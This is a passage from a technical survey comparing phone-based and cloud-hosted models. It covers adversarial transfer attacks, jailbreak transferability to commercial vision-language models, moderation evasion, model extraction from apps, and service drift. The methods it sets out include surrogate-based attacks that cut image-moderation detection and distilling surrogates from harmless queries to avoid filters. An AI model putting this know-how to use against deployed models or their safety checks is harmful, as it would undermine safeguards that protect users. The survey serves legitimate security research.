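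Hong and colleagues also tested a "once-for-all" network, from which developers can cut smaller networks without further training. Attacking through each of six such smaller networks reduced the average number of queries per attack from 2,726 to between 22 and 122, and at least 98 percent of the attacks succeeded. Using an unrelated MobileNetV2 instead reduced the average only to 1,388.

### Why similar gradients make attacks transfer

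For a small change $\delta$ to an image, the server model's loss rises by about $\delta \cdot g_s$, where $g_s$ is the server model's gradient. An attacker who has only the local model moves along that model's gradient instead. If the change has length $\varepsilon$ and the angle between the two gradients is $\theta$, then

$$\delta \cdot g_s = \varepsilon\,\|g_s\|\cos\theta$$

If the local and cloud models' gradients point the same way, the cosine between them is 1 and the attack works as well as it would with the cloud model's weights. A cosine of 0.3 gives 30 percent of that effect. This is still much better than guessing, because a random direction across the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient. The experiments limited the change to each colour value rather than the total length of the change, but the same reasoning applies approximately.

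Hong and colleagues measured the cosine for each CIFAR-10 pair. Attacks transferred best from the quantized and pruned copies, which had the highest cosines, and worst for the pair with the lowest. Attacks became much harder when the cosine was below about 0.4. Comparing the models' internal activations was less useful, because two networks can learn the same features but store them in a different order.

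Training a copy of the ResNet50 for another 200 passes through the data raised the average number of queries only from 20 to 70 and did not lower the success rate. This makes it more plausible that attacks transfer between Apple's device and server models, though Apple may have changed its models far more during specialisation than this training changed the copy.

### Tests on commercial services

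Researchers had already fooled live cloud classifiers without a local version. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas and colleagues made Google's Cloud Vision service give wrong answers they had chosen in advance. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Guo, Gardner and colleagues attacked the same service with a program of fewer than 20 lines. The program picks a random direction from a fixed set, then adds it to or subtracts it from the image.

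Hong and colleagues tested whether a published local model would help attack real products, using two services that prepare a server model and a local model for customers. On Amazon's SageMaker Edge, the two models were functionally identical except for quantization and the software libraries that ran them. Nearly all attacks succeeded with fewer than 20 queries.

Google's AutoML gave a very different result. Query attacks on its cloud model succeeded 23 percent of the time without a local model, 20 percent with Google's local model, and 35 percent with a SqueezeNet that the researchers had trained themselves. Google's local model did better in one-step transfer attacks, with a relative fooling rate of 0.14 compared with 0.05 or less for the researchers' own models. With ten steps, its rate was 0.10, no better than theirs.

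Google's cloud model returned only the predicted label, so the attacker could not see whether a small change had brought the model closer to an error. The model also accepted only whole-number colour values, so rounding removed the fractional changes that a query attack may test.

Hong and colleagues say rounding is also the main reason the ten-step transfer attack did poorly. This is less convincing, because each step in their experiments changed a value by two whole colour levels. Rounding should then matter much less, unless the attack started from a random fractional offset.

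Google supplied the local model as a TFLite file, so the researchers could not compute its gradients directly. They assumed that an attacker could recover the weights, and built a substitute with approximate gradients. They describe the resulting attack as much weaker than a normal white-box attack. A current attacker might do better with a conversion tool such as REOM. The AutoML result could mean that Google's two models were dissimilar, or that the attack was too weak to exploit their similarity.

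### Making the local model a worse surrogate

A provider could avoid the problem by training the local model with different data, code and architecture. That would mean maintaining two development projects, and the local model would often be less accurate. Hong and colleagues propose a cheaper defence called similarity-unpairing, which trains the local model a little further with a penalty for having gradients like the server model's:

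$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\cos(g_o, g_s)$$

Here $g_o$ is the local model's gradient and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra training takes about a tenth as long as training the server model.

The table compares query attacks before and after the defence. In each case, the researchers made the local model first and then applied the extra training.

| Local model | Average queries, before → after | Success (%), before → after | Local model's accuracy (%), before → after |
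|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full-size copy | 29 → 3,412 | 100 → 15 | 92 → 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit copy | 14 → 1,132 | 100 → 74 | 91 → 91 |
| CIFAR-10, pruned copy | 20 → 881 | 100 → 81 | 88 → 91 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled ResNet18 | 752 → 2,337 | 85 → 43 | 88 → 84 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled NASNet | 1,714 → 1,114 | 62 → 78 | 82 → 88 |
| ImageNet, 8-bit copy | 13 → 240 | 100 → 97 | 76 → 73 |
| ImageNet, pruned copy | 12 → 64 | 100 → 98 | 73 → 74 |

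The defence worked best on a full-size copy, which a provider would not put on a phone. On ImageNet it slowed attacks, but nearly all still succeeded. The defence made the distilled NASNet a better surrogate, perhaps because the extra training also raised its accuracy and brought its behaviour closer to the server model's.

The penalty is lowest when the two gradients point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1). An attacker who realised this could reverse the local model's gradient. This might help explain why a very strong penalty backfired on the full-size copy. When the researchers raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, the attack's success rate rose from 15 percent back to 97 percent, and the copy's accuracy fell to 72 percent. They also leave open whether stronger attacks could defeat the defence, and whether an attacker could learn more from several successive versions of a local model.

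Adversarial training of the local model did not solve the problem either. Attackers who used adversarially trained local models still succeeded against the ordinary server model 44 to 59 percent of the time, and those local models were only 75 to 83 percent accurate. Hong and colleagues compare this with 34 percent success after similarity-unpairing, but that figure is for a full-size model. With the 8-bit copy, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time after similarity-unpairing, so adversarial training gave better protection there but lowered accuracy more.

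When the researchers adversarially trained the server model instead, it became more robust, but its accuracy fell from 91 to 80 percent. Query attacks then succeeded 23 percent of the time when the attacker had no local model and 64 percent when the attacker had a quantized copy, so publishing the copy removed much of the gain in robustness.

### From open-weight models to current cloud services

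The classifiers in these experiments are small and old compared with current cloud models, which can describe photos and answer questions about them. Attackers now have many open-weight models to use as surrogates. Recent experiments show that image attacks can transfer from these surrogates to hosted models, even when a different organisation made the hosted model.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photos using three open versions of the vision-language model CLIP. For each photo they chose a different target image, such as a market scene, and adjusted the photo's pixels until CLIP represented the two images similarly. They then asked hosted models to describe the altered photo. An attack succeeded if a judge model scored the similarity between the descriptions of the altered photo and the target image above 0.5 out of 1.

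Across ten commercial models, the attack succeeded 77 percent of the time, without sending any queries to those models while preparing the images. These experiments allowed changes of up to 16 colour levels. On a subset of six models, Nie and colleagues varied this limit:

| Largest change per colour value | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 47.7 |
| 12 | 67.3 |
| 16 | 81.4 |

The limit of 8 is the same as in the 2022 experiments, but the task is harder because the attacker has to make the model describe a particular scene, not just make an error. With a limit of 16 levels, using one version of CLIP instead of three reduced the success rate from 81 to 60 percent.

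The attack also worked on image moderation, the kind of task that motivated the 2022 study. GPT-5.5 detected 76 percent of unsafe images before the attack and 9 percent afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 66 to 1 percent. Longer reasoning helps language models ignore some planted instructions, but it did not reliably help against this attack. The attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 was 64 percent without reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort, perhaps because the reasoning started from an incorrect reading of the photo.

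In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report similar results with five open surrogates and the same limit of 16. Their attack succeeded 75 percent of the time on six commercial models. In August 2026 they tested it on five newer models, where its success rate averaged 67 percent and ranged from 56 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81 percent on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

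Cleaning up images before they reached the model made the attack less successful but did not stop it. In a smaller test with 100 image pairs per model, the attack's average success rate was 86 percent with no defence, 80 percent after JPEG compression, and 59 percent with DISCO, a network trained to remove adversarial changes. A cloud provider could add this step without telling anyone, and an app developer could add it before a local model.

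Two earlier transfer attacks, COA and AnyAttack, succeeded in less than 1 percent of Jia and colleagues' attempts on commercial models. Their success rates on open-weight models were almost as low, at 0.2 and 1.2 percent, so these failures are weak evidence about the security of cloud hosting. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) does find that direct transfer works less well against commercial models than against open ones, and attributes this to larger differences between commercial models and the surrogates. Its attacks worked better when they used several surrogates and varied versions of the image.

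None of these studies used a provider's own local model as the surrogate. Such a model might work better than CLIP, but it would help an attacker less than it would have in 2022. If unrelated open models already give the attacker a 75 percent success rate, publishing a local model can raise that rate by at most 25 percentage points. The increase could be larger where unrelated surrogates work poorly, as they have with image jailbreaks.

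### Jailbreaks that transfer and jailbreaks that don't

Image jailbreaks use an altered picture rather than special wording to get past a model's refusals. In two studies from 2024, researchers failed to transfer them between models that accept pictures and text. Text jailbreaks did transfer between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025).

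Imagine two networks that give the same output for every input but store their intermediate results differently, as if one had rotated the other's coordinates. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. A change to the intermediate results of one network, however, points in an almost random direction in the other. If each intermediate result consists of $H$ numbers, the average share of the harm that carries over is about

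$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H$ = 4,096 this is 1.2 percent, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that in many of these models, an image acts like a change to the model's intermediate results, because an encoder turns the image into vectors and inserts them into the language model. Text enters all the models in a shared form. In their experiments with 16 open models, text jailbreaks tuned on two models succeeded against others between 0 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. Image jailbreaks transferred only between models that represented images in very similar ways.

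The attacks with CLIP probably succeed because they change what the photo seems to show, and separately trained encoders tend to agree on what a photo shows. A jailbreak also has to steer the language model behind the encoder. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, attribute the earlier failures to fitting a single surrogate too closely. They report better transfer after varying the image and aiming for a general meaning instead of exact words.

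If this explanation is right, image jailbreaks could transfer well between paired models. Quantizing a model changes its intermediate results only slightly, so a quantized copy would lack the mismatch that protects an unrelated model.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a similar pattern for text. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity by checking whether two models placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other well. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses.

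The researchers then made surrogates more similar to their targets by training them on the targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks developed on these surrogates transferred better. The same training had almost no effect on similarity between models from one family, such as the Llama 3 models with 8 and 3 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because smaller models often already learn from larger ones or from the same data. If so, a provider that distils its phone model from its cloud model has already made the two more similar, which helps an attacker use the phone model as a surrogate.

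They tested no hosted models. The best-known transfer of text jailbreaks to cloud services was in 2023, from the open model Vicuna to models including GPT-4 and Claude 1. Repeating the distillation experiment against a current cloud model would require collecting tens of thousands of its answers, but every question could be harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests would have nothing to block.

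## Measurements of phones and cloud services in ordinary use

In everyday use, most inputs come from people who want the model to work. These inputs can still differ from the training data because cameras add noise and apps compress photos. Providers can also change a cloud model from one day to the next. Researchers have measured these effects on phones and commercial services. Such measurements cover more of the product than experiments on model files do, but researchers often can't tell which part caused an error.

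### Five phones, one scene

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues photographed the same scenes with five phones: a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR, and models from LG, HTC and Motorola. The phones stood on a mount in front of a computer screen, in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, which the researchers photographed from five angles, producing 68,125 photos. They classified all the photos with the same MobileNetV2 network, without changing its weights.

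The network's accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59 and 64 percent. But for 14 to 17 percent of the images, it labeled at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other's incorrectly. This can happen even when accuracy is similar because the errors may be on different images. For example, if the network mislabels 10 of 100 images from each of two phones, and no image is mislabeled for both, its accuracy is 90 percent for each phone, but the results conflict for 20 images.

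Even photos from the same phone can get conflicting labels. The Galaxy S10 took two photos of a water bottle a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the network labelled one of them "bubble". But conflicts within one phone model were much rarer than between models. The rate also depends on how many phones a study compares, since a single wrong label is enough for an image to count as a conflict.

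For most of the conflicting images, the network assigned low confidence to both its correct and incorrect labels. This fits the small-margin explanation from the compression experiments.

### Where the differences come from

Cidon and colleagues then varied one stage at a time. For compression and camera processing, they started from raw photos taken with the iPhone and the Samsung.

| What varied | Accuracy (%) | Images with conflicting results (%) |
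|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0 to 54.5 | 7.6 |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9 to 55.2 | 9.7 |
| Software that processes the raw photo | 50.0 to 54.8 | 14.1 |
| Phone processor and operating system | – | 0.6 |

These percentages overlap, so they do not add up to the total. The figure for camera processing is the least direct. A phone's image signal processor corrects the colours, removes noise and turns the sensor's data into a visible picture. The researchers could not access this whole process on any phone, so they used Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick as substitutes. Two phone makers' processors could differ from each other more or less than these programs do.

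The researchers ran the network on five other phones, using the same image files, to test whether the processor or operating system affected the results. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced slightly different results from the other three because they decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. All five phones produced the same results with PNG files. Changing the chip also had little effect in the robot experiments.

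Most of the variation therefore arose before the model ran. Moving the model to the cloud would not remove this variation, because the provider would receive photos from the same cameras, perhaps compressed further for upload. A provider could decode every file with the same software, but that would remove only the smallest difference in the table.

### Training a model to tolerate different cameras

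A developer can reduce these conflicts with stability training, which penalises a network for responding differently to a photo $x$ and an altered version $x'$:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha L_s(x,x')$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary classification loss, $L_s$ measures the difference between the two responses, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Cidon and colleagues computed that difference from either the network's internal representation of the image or its probabilities for each label. They trained networks on Samsung photos and several kinds of altered versions of them, then counted conflicts between the networks' answers on Samsung and iPhone photos.

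| Altered version used in training | Conflicts, penalty on descriptions (%) | Conflicts, penalty on probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary extra training) | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| iPhone photo of the same scene | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| One of ten iPhone photos per class | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Software changes to colour, brightness and compression | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The researchers describe the best result as a reduction of about 75 percent. Part of that came from ordinary extra training, and the penalty reduced conflicts by 46 percent compared with that training. Software distortion did nearly as well and needs no photos from the second phone, so a developer could use it to prepare for phones that are not yet on sale.

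Two other fixes suit fewer apps. Processing raw photos the same way on both phones reduced conflicts by 11.5 percent, but only two of the five phones could save raw photos. Counting a result as correct if the right label was among the top three reduced conflicts by about 30 percent. This would suit a photo search, but not an app that must act on a single answer.

A local model can also adapt after release, as in the method that Cha and colleagues tested on quantized models. But if each copy adjusts to its owner's photos, the copies gradually diverge, and test results for the released file no longer apply to them exactly.

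### A language model in a phone game

Unlike a classifier, which always returns one of its labels, a language model can also fail by answering in a form the app can't use. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of building Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game with a local language model. The game can run a version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 2.6 billion parameters on phones with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, and it uses Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters on phones with less.

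At first, the model had to generate whole puzzles, each with a word of a given length, a category, a difficulty rating and five hints. It had to return them in JSON, a text format with named fields that the app's code could read. Several things went wrong:

- In 30 to 50 percent of early attempts, the word had the wrong number of letters. Adding emphatic rules and examples to the prompt lowered this to 10 to 15 percent.
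- Most early answers included extra formatting marks that the app's code did not expect. About 20 to 30 percent still did after the prompt forbade them.
- The model sometimes translated the field names into the language of the puzzle, so the app couldn't find the fields.
- The runtime occasionally produced a corrupted character, which made an otherwise valid answer unreadable.
- Qwen3 began to repeat itself after about three puzzles in one session, and Gemma after five to seven.
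- Generating the first seven puzzles took between one and three minutes, during which the player had to wait.

Oliveira's main remedy was to give the model less to do. If each field has a probability $p$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ fields are right is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each field is independently wrong with probability $p$ = 20 percent, five fields are all correct 33 percent of the time and two fields are both correct 64 percent of the time. The final version of the app is reliable, although the model is no more robust. The app takes the word from a prepared list, and the model writes only three short hints. If the model fails, the app shows stock hints such as the number of letters. Wrong word lengths disappeared because the model no longer chose the words.

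The percentages are one developer's estimates, and the observations about repetition come from about 15 informal sessions. Oliveira writes that cloud models almost always produce valid JSON, but does not report testing one on the same prompts. Small model size is a likely cause of several of these failures, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters would probably miscount letters on a server too.

The account also describes differences between the models on different phones, which Cidon and colleagues excluded by using the same network on every phone. Android offers apps a shared local model, Gemini Nano, on selected high-end phones. According to the list Oliveira consulted in May 2026, Pixel 9 phones had version 2 and Pixel 10 phones had version 3. Two people using the same app may therefore be using different models, and a test on one phone may not apply to the other.

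### Noise tests of cloud vision services

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) ran an early test of a commercial cloud model on degraded photos. They added impulse noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values in a photo to 0 or 255. They raised the share of altered values from 5 percent in steps of 5 points until Google's service returned only unrelated labels. At 10 percent noise, it labelled a teapot "Biology".

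Google's service first failed at an average of 14.25 percent noise across 100 ImageNet photos, and had failed on all of them by 35 percent. On 40 photos of faces, it stopped detecting the face at an average of 23.8 percent. People could still recognise the objects and faces. When the researchers filtered out the noise before sending the photos, the service mostly returned the original labels, so Google could have made it more robust without retraining the model.

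Two years later, *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service as more robust to altered inputs than before, but found that rotating a photo could still change its labels. Customers could again work around the weakness themselves by preprocessing the rotated photos before sending them, which restored most of the original labels.

In May 2021, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson ran a much larger test, reported in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021). They took 66,662 photos and made 75 degraded copies of each, using the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C at five levels of severity. They sent more than 5 million images to face detection services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at a total cost of about $17,500.

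Most of the photos had no record of where the faces were, so Dooley and colleagues counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in the degraded copy than in the original. This measures consistency rather than correctness, but it correlated strongly (0.91) with a standard measure of detection quality in a sample of 772 photos with hand-drawn boxes around the faces.

The average error rate was at least 7 percent for every service on every dataset. Google's service handled noise better than the other two, but averaged over all corruptions, it did worse than Microsoft's on every dataset. The researchers suggest that Google might filter noise before detection, as Hosseini and colleagues had recommended. But Google may use different models for labelling objects and finding faces, so the noise result doesn't show that Google fixed the weakness found in 2017.

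Errors were also unevenly distributed, which an average over all users would not show. On one dataset, photos of dimly lit people were 60 percent more likely to cause an error, and photos of people with darker skin were about 25 percent more likely.

### Refusing a bad photo

A service can also respond to a degraded photo by rejecting it. *OODFace* (2024) tested three commercial face recognition services and reported rejections separately from wrong answers. These are some of the results for the service from the Chinese company iFLYTEK:

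| Corruption | Photos rejected (%) | Accuracy on accepted photos (%) | Accuracy counting rejections as errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Fog | 7.4 | 92.2 | 85.4 |
| Defocus blur | 1.2 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 71.8 | 91.7 | 25.9 |

The service returned a result less than a third of the time with Gaussian noise, but those results were usually right. With blur, it nearly always returned a result but made more mistakes. Which problem is worse depends on the use. When a bank checks selfies, for example, a wrong match could let a stranger in, while a customer whose noisy photo is rejected can take another. A local app could also reject bad photos, so a comparison between a phone and a cloud service needs to record rejections as well as accuracy.

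### Cloud models that change without notice

Test results for cloud services also go out of date. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested commercial services for speech recognition, sentiment analysis and facial emotion recognition on the same datasets in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. Because the inputs were the same, the researchers could attribute these changes to updates to the services.

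Some updates made the services less accurate. IBM's accuracy on spoken digits fell by 7 percentage points, partly because the new version often labeled "four" as "five". Other updates had mixed results. Amazon's sentiment service became more accurate on three text datasets but less accurate on film reviews. *HAPI* (2022), a collection of more than 1.7 million predictions made by commercial services between 2020 and 2022, shows that the types of error can change even when overall accuracy does not.

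The best-known measurement of change in a cloud-hosted language model is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 could identify prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. The researchers attribute part of GPT-4's decline to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, so the drop does not reflect arithmetic ability alone.

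*Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) reports that developers using cloud vision services did not get adequate information about how the services changed over time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that language model providers can still change weights, safety policies and servers while the network address stays the same, and proposes that companies using a hosted model test it themselves.

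*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way for outsiders to monitor AI services for changes. The study covered 189 endpoints from ten providers, with hourly requests for more than four months. Each request returned a single token with its log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens. A sudden shift in these scores suggests that something has changed. The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

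All but three of these changes affected open-weight models, whose published weights might lead users to expect stability. The count also depends on how many endpoints of each kind the researchers monitored, so it does not show that closed models change less often. Two of the providers declined to give details when asked, but one of them, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly.

An outsider can detect that a cloud-hosted model has changed more easily than explain the change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, distillation, new system prompts and further reinforcement learning among the possible modifications. Any of them might make a model more or less robust, but a change in one token's probability doesn't show which modification was made or how it affected robustness.

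### Endpoints that serve something else

A hosted model can also differ from its description from the start. *Model Equality Testing*, the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints, collects about ten answers per prompt from both an endpoint and the published weights, then counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Calling this count $k$, the distance between the sources is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

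Here $p$ and $p'$ are answers from the published weights, $q$ and $q'$ are answers from the endpoint, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the distance is close to zero.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Only two providers had disclosed changes that could affect the answers, and one of them, Together.ai, disclosed quantization but passed every test. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Such differences are not necessarily defects, and their size correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy on coding problems. The audit did not test noisy or hostile inputs.

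Unofficial resellers are a more serious problem. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its answers to selected questions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 84 percent accurate through Google's service and about 37 percent accurate through the resellers.

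Fingerprints are probabilistic, so a failed test does not prove that a reseller substituted another model. But the resellers' endpoints sometimes gave safer answers than the official ones and sometimes scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. Researchers who test a jailbreak through such a service may publish an attack success rate for the wrong model.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A provider's engineering report can explain problems that outside tests only detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

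The longest-lasting fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8 percent of requests. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

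Another fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The remaining fault involved numerical precision. Anthropic had earlier found that parts of the calculation on Google's TPU chips used 16 bits and others 32, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. A late August change that was meant to fix this properly removed a temporary workaround and exposed a different error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending partly on how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

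These faults show that a cloud service does not always behave the same for everyone. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and also offers it through Amazon and Google. The routing fault affected up to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, at most 0.18 percent on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. Differences between machines are easy to see on phones, but they can also exist inside a cloud service, where users cannot tell which machine handled their request.

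The faults were hard to find despite central control. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic deployed a fix for the routing fault 30 days after the fault began, and completed the rollout to Amazon's service two weeks later. It has since added checks for unexpected characters and said that it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

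### Scattered errors and central changes

A local model's errors depend on the camera, the runtime and sometimes the version of the model on each phone, and the developer may never hear about them. Users who don't install updates keep the old model, even as the world and their cameras change. But because the model file is fixed, a test result from January should still apply in June if the app and operating system also stay the same.

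For a cloud model, the same test may apply to a version that no longer exists. But the provider can return all users to an older version at once. Anthropic removed the fault that produced stray characters this way, eight days after introducing it. When a local model comes with the operating system, as Apple's does, a system update can also change the model an app uses, even if the app's own code stays the same.

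Most of the studies of how services changed over time used ordinary test data, so they show changes in accuracy and behaviour but not in robustness. A service could become more accurate on clean photos and less accurate on noisy ones, or the reverse. The noise tests don't show how robustness changed either, because they used different photos, tasks and measures in different years.

These tests also do not compare local models with cloud models. Cidon and colleagues gave photos from different phones to one network, while Dooley and colleagues gave the same degraded photos to three cloud services but not to a model running on a phone. Researchers could combine the two designs by photographing each scene with several phones and running every saved file through both a local and a cloud model for the same task.

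Researchers comparing a phone model with a cloud model on the same degraded photos would have to run the tests over a short period and record the model versions, in case the cloud model changed. They would also need to count how often only one of the models was wrong, since two models with equal accuracy can fail on different photos. Testing each model on clean photos of the same scenes would show how much of any difference came from the degradation. To measure the effect of location alone, they would have to run the same model file with the same software on the phone and in the cloud.

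## Measurements of model extraction from apps and through cloud interfaces

Where a model runs affects how hard it is for an attacker to copy. If it runs locally, its file is already on the attacker's phone, and they only need to make it readable. A cloud provider keeps the file on its own servers, so the attacker usually has to reconstruct the model from its answers.

### Reading the file or capturing it in memory

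Anyone can download an Android app, unpack it with free tools and look for a model file. If the developer has encrypted the file, the attacker can run the app on their own phone and copy the decrypted weights from memory.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured both routes. They collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that contained models. To tell which files were encrypted, they calculated each file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look:

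$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of bytes in the file with the value $i$. If all 256 values are equally common, $H$ is 8, and encrypted files come very close to this. For unencrypted model files, $H$ was typically between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers excluded compressed files, which also look random, and counted a remaining file as encrypted if its $H$ was above 7.99.

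By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41 percent) did not encrypt their models. The share was much higher on Google Play (131 of 178 apps) than in the Chinese stores (471 of 1,290).

For the second route, the researchers tried to run 82 apps that seemed to use encrypted models. They got the feature that used the model to work in 29 apps and captured decrypted models from 18 of those (62 percent). Many of the other apps were hard to test for reasons unrelated to how their models were protected. Some loan and banking apps, for example, required a local bank account, so an attacker with one might have extracted more models.

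Extra layers of encryption did not stop the researchers from capturing models in memory. One loan app encrypted each model separately, packed them into one file and encrypted that file too, but the readable models still appeared in memory. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the description of the inputs the model takes, which the researchers also recovered from memory.

A single extraction can affect many apps, because developers often license the same model from a specialist supplier. The models taken from the 18 apps were used in 347 apps in total. One model for liveness detection, which checks that a live person and not a photo is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps.

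Liveness detection was the most common use of local models, found in 872 of 1,468 apps. Sun and colleagues found no security-critical uses among 1,341 apps that called cloud models from Google, Amazon or Baidu. Developers in this sample therefore tended to put identity checks on the phone, where the person being checked may be the attacker.

### Newer counts and iPhone apps

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts a model from an Android app, modifies it and puts it back. The tool worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. Because extraction is the first step, at least 81 percent of these apps had a model that an outsider could extract.

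Encryption was a bigger obstacle in a pilot test for the same study. The memory capture method from 2020 failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some captured copies lacked information needed to use them, such as how to prepare the input. In other cases, the app decrypted its model with functions that the method did not recognise.

Surveys of app packages miss models that apps download later or that come with the operating system. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained the software for running a model but no model file, and concluded that these apps download one after installation. Language models are large, so developers have more reason to deliver them this way. Surveys of small image classifiers therefore provide little evidence of how easily someone could extract the language model that Apple builds into its operating system.

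Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 iPhone apps for *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* and found 1,883 models in 334 of them. The sample was not random, because they searched for apps with suitable features and for iPhone versions of Android apps already known to contain models. Among the 2,312 top free apps, 190 (about 8 percent) contained models.

The most common format was Apple's Core ML, used by 37 percent of the models whose format the researchers could identify. They describe Core ML as a grey box, meaning outsiders can see a model's structure but cannot easily get its weights. An attacker may be able to get the weights from the Android version of the same app instead. Hu and colleagues found 62 models that had the same structure and weights on both platforms but were stored as Core ML on the iPhone and as the more readable TFLite on Android.

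Attacks on ten Core ML models had an average success rate of 75 percent. Real apps also accepted altered inputs that were entered by hand, but this does not show that an attacker could deliver such inputs to another user.

Most developers did not reuse their models so directly. Hu and colleagues examined 226 models in 62 iPhone apps and looked for the same features in the Android versions. For 34 of the models, the Android app used a cloud model instead. A company can therefore keep a model on its servers for Android users while iPhone users have a model for the same task on their phones.

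### Recovering gradients from an inference-only file

The files in these apps support inference only, which means running the model forwards. To see what is missing, consider one layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds numbers $b$, and replaces negative results with zero:

$$y = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

An attacker needs to know how the loss changes with the input. The backward pass for this layer is

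$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial x} = W^{\top}\left(m \odot \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial y}\right)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for each output above zero and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The weights are in the file, and running the model forward gives the mask. The attacker lacks only software that performs this calculation for every layer.

According to *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022), Google's tool for converting TFLite files back into a trainable format has been obsolete since version 1.9 of its TensorFlow software. An attacker now has to rebuild the model in a framework that supports training, by recreating each operation in the right order, copying the weights and converting quantized values back into ordinary numbers. The attacker can check the conversion by comparing the outputs of the original and rebuilt models on the same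 inputs.

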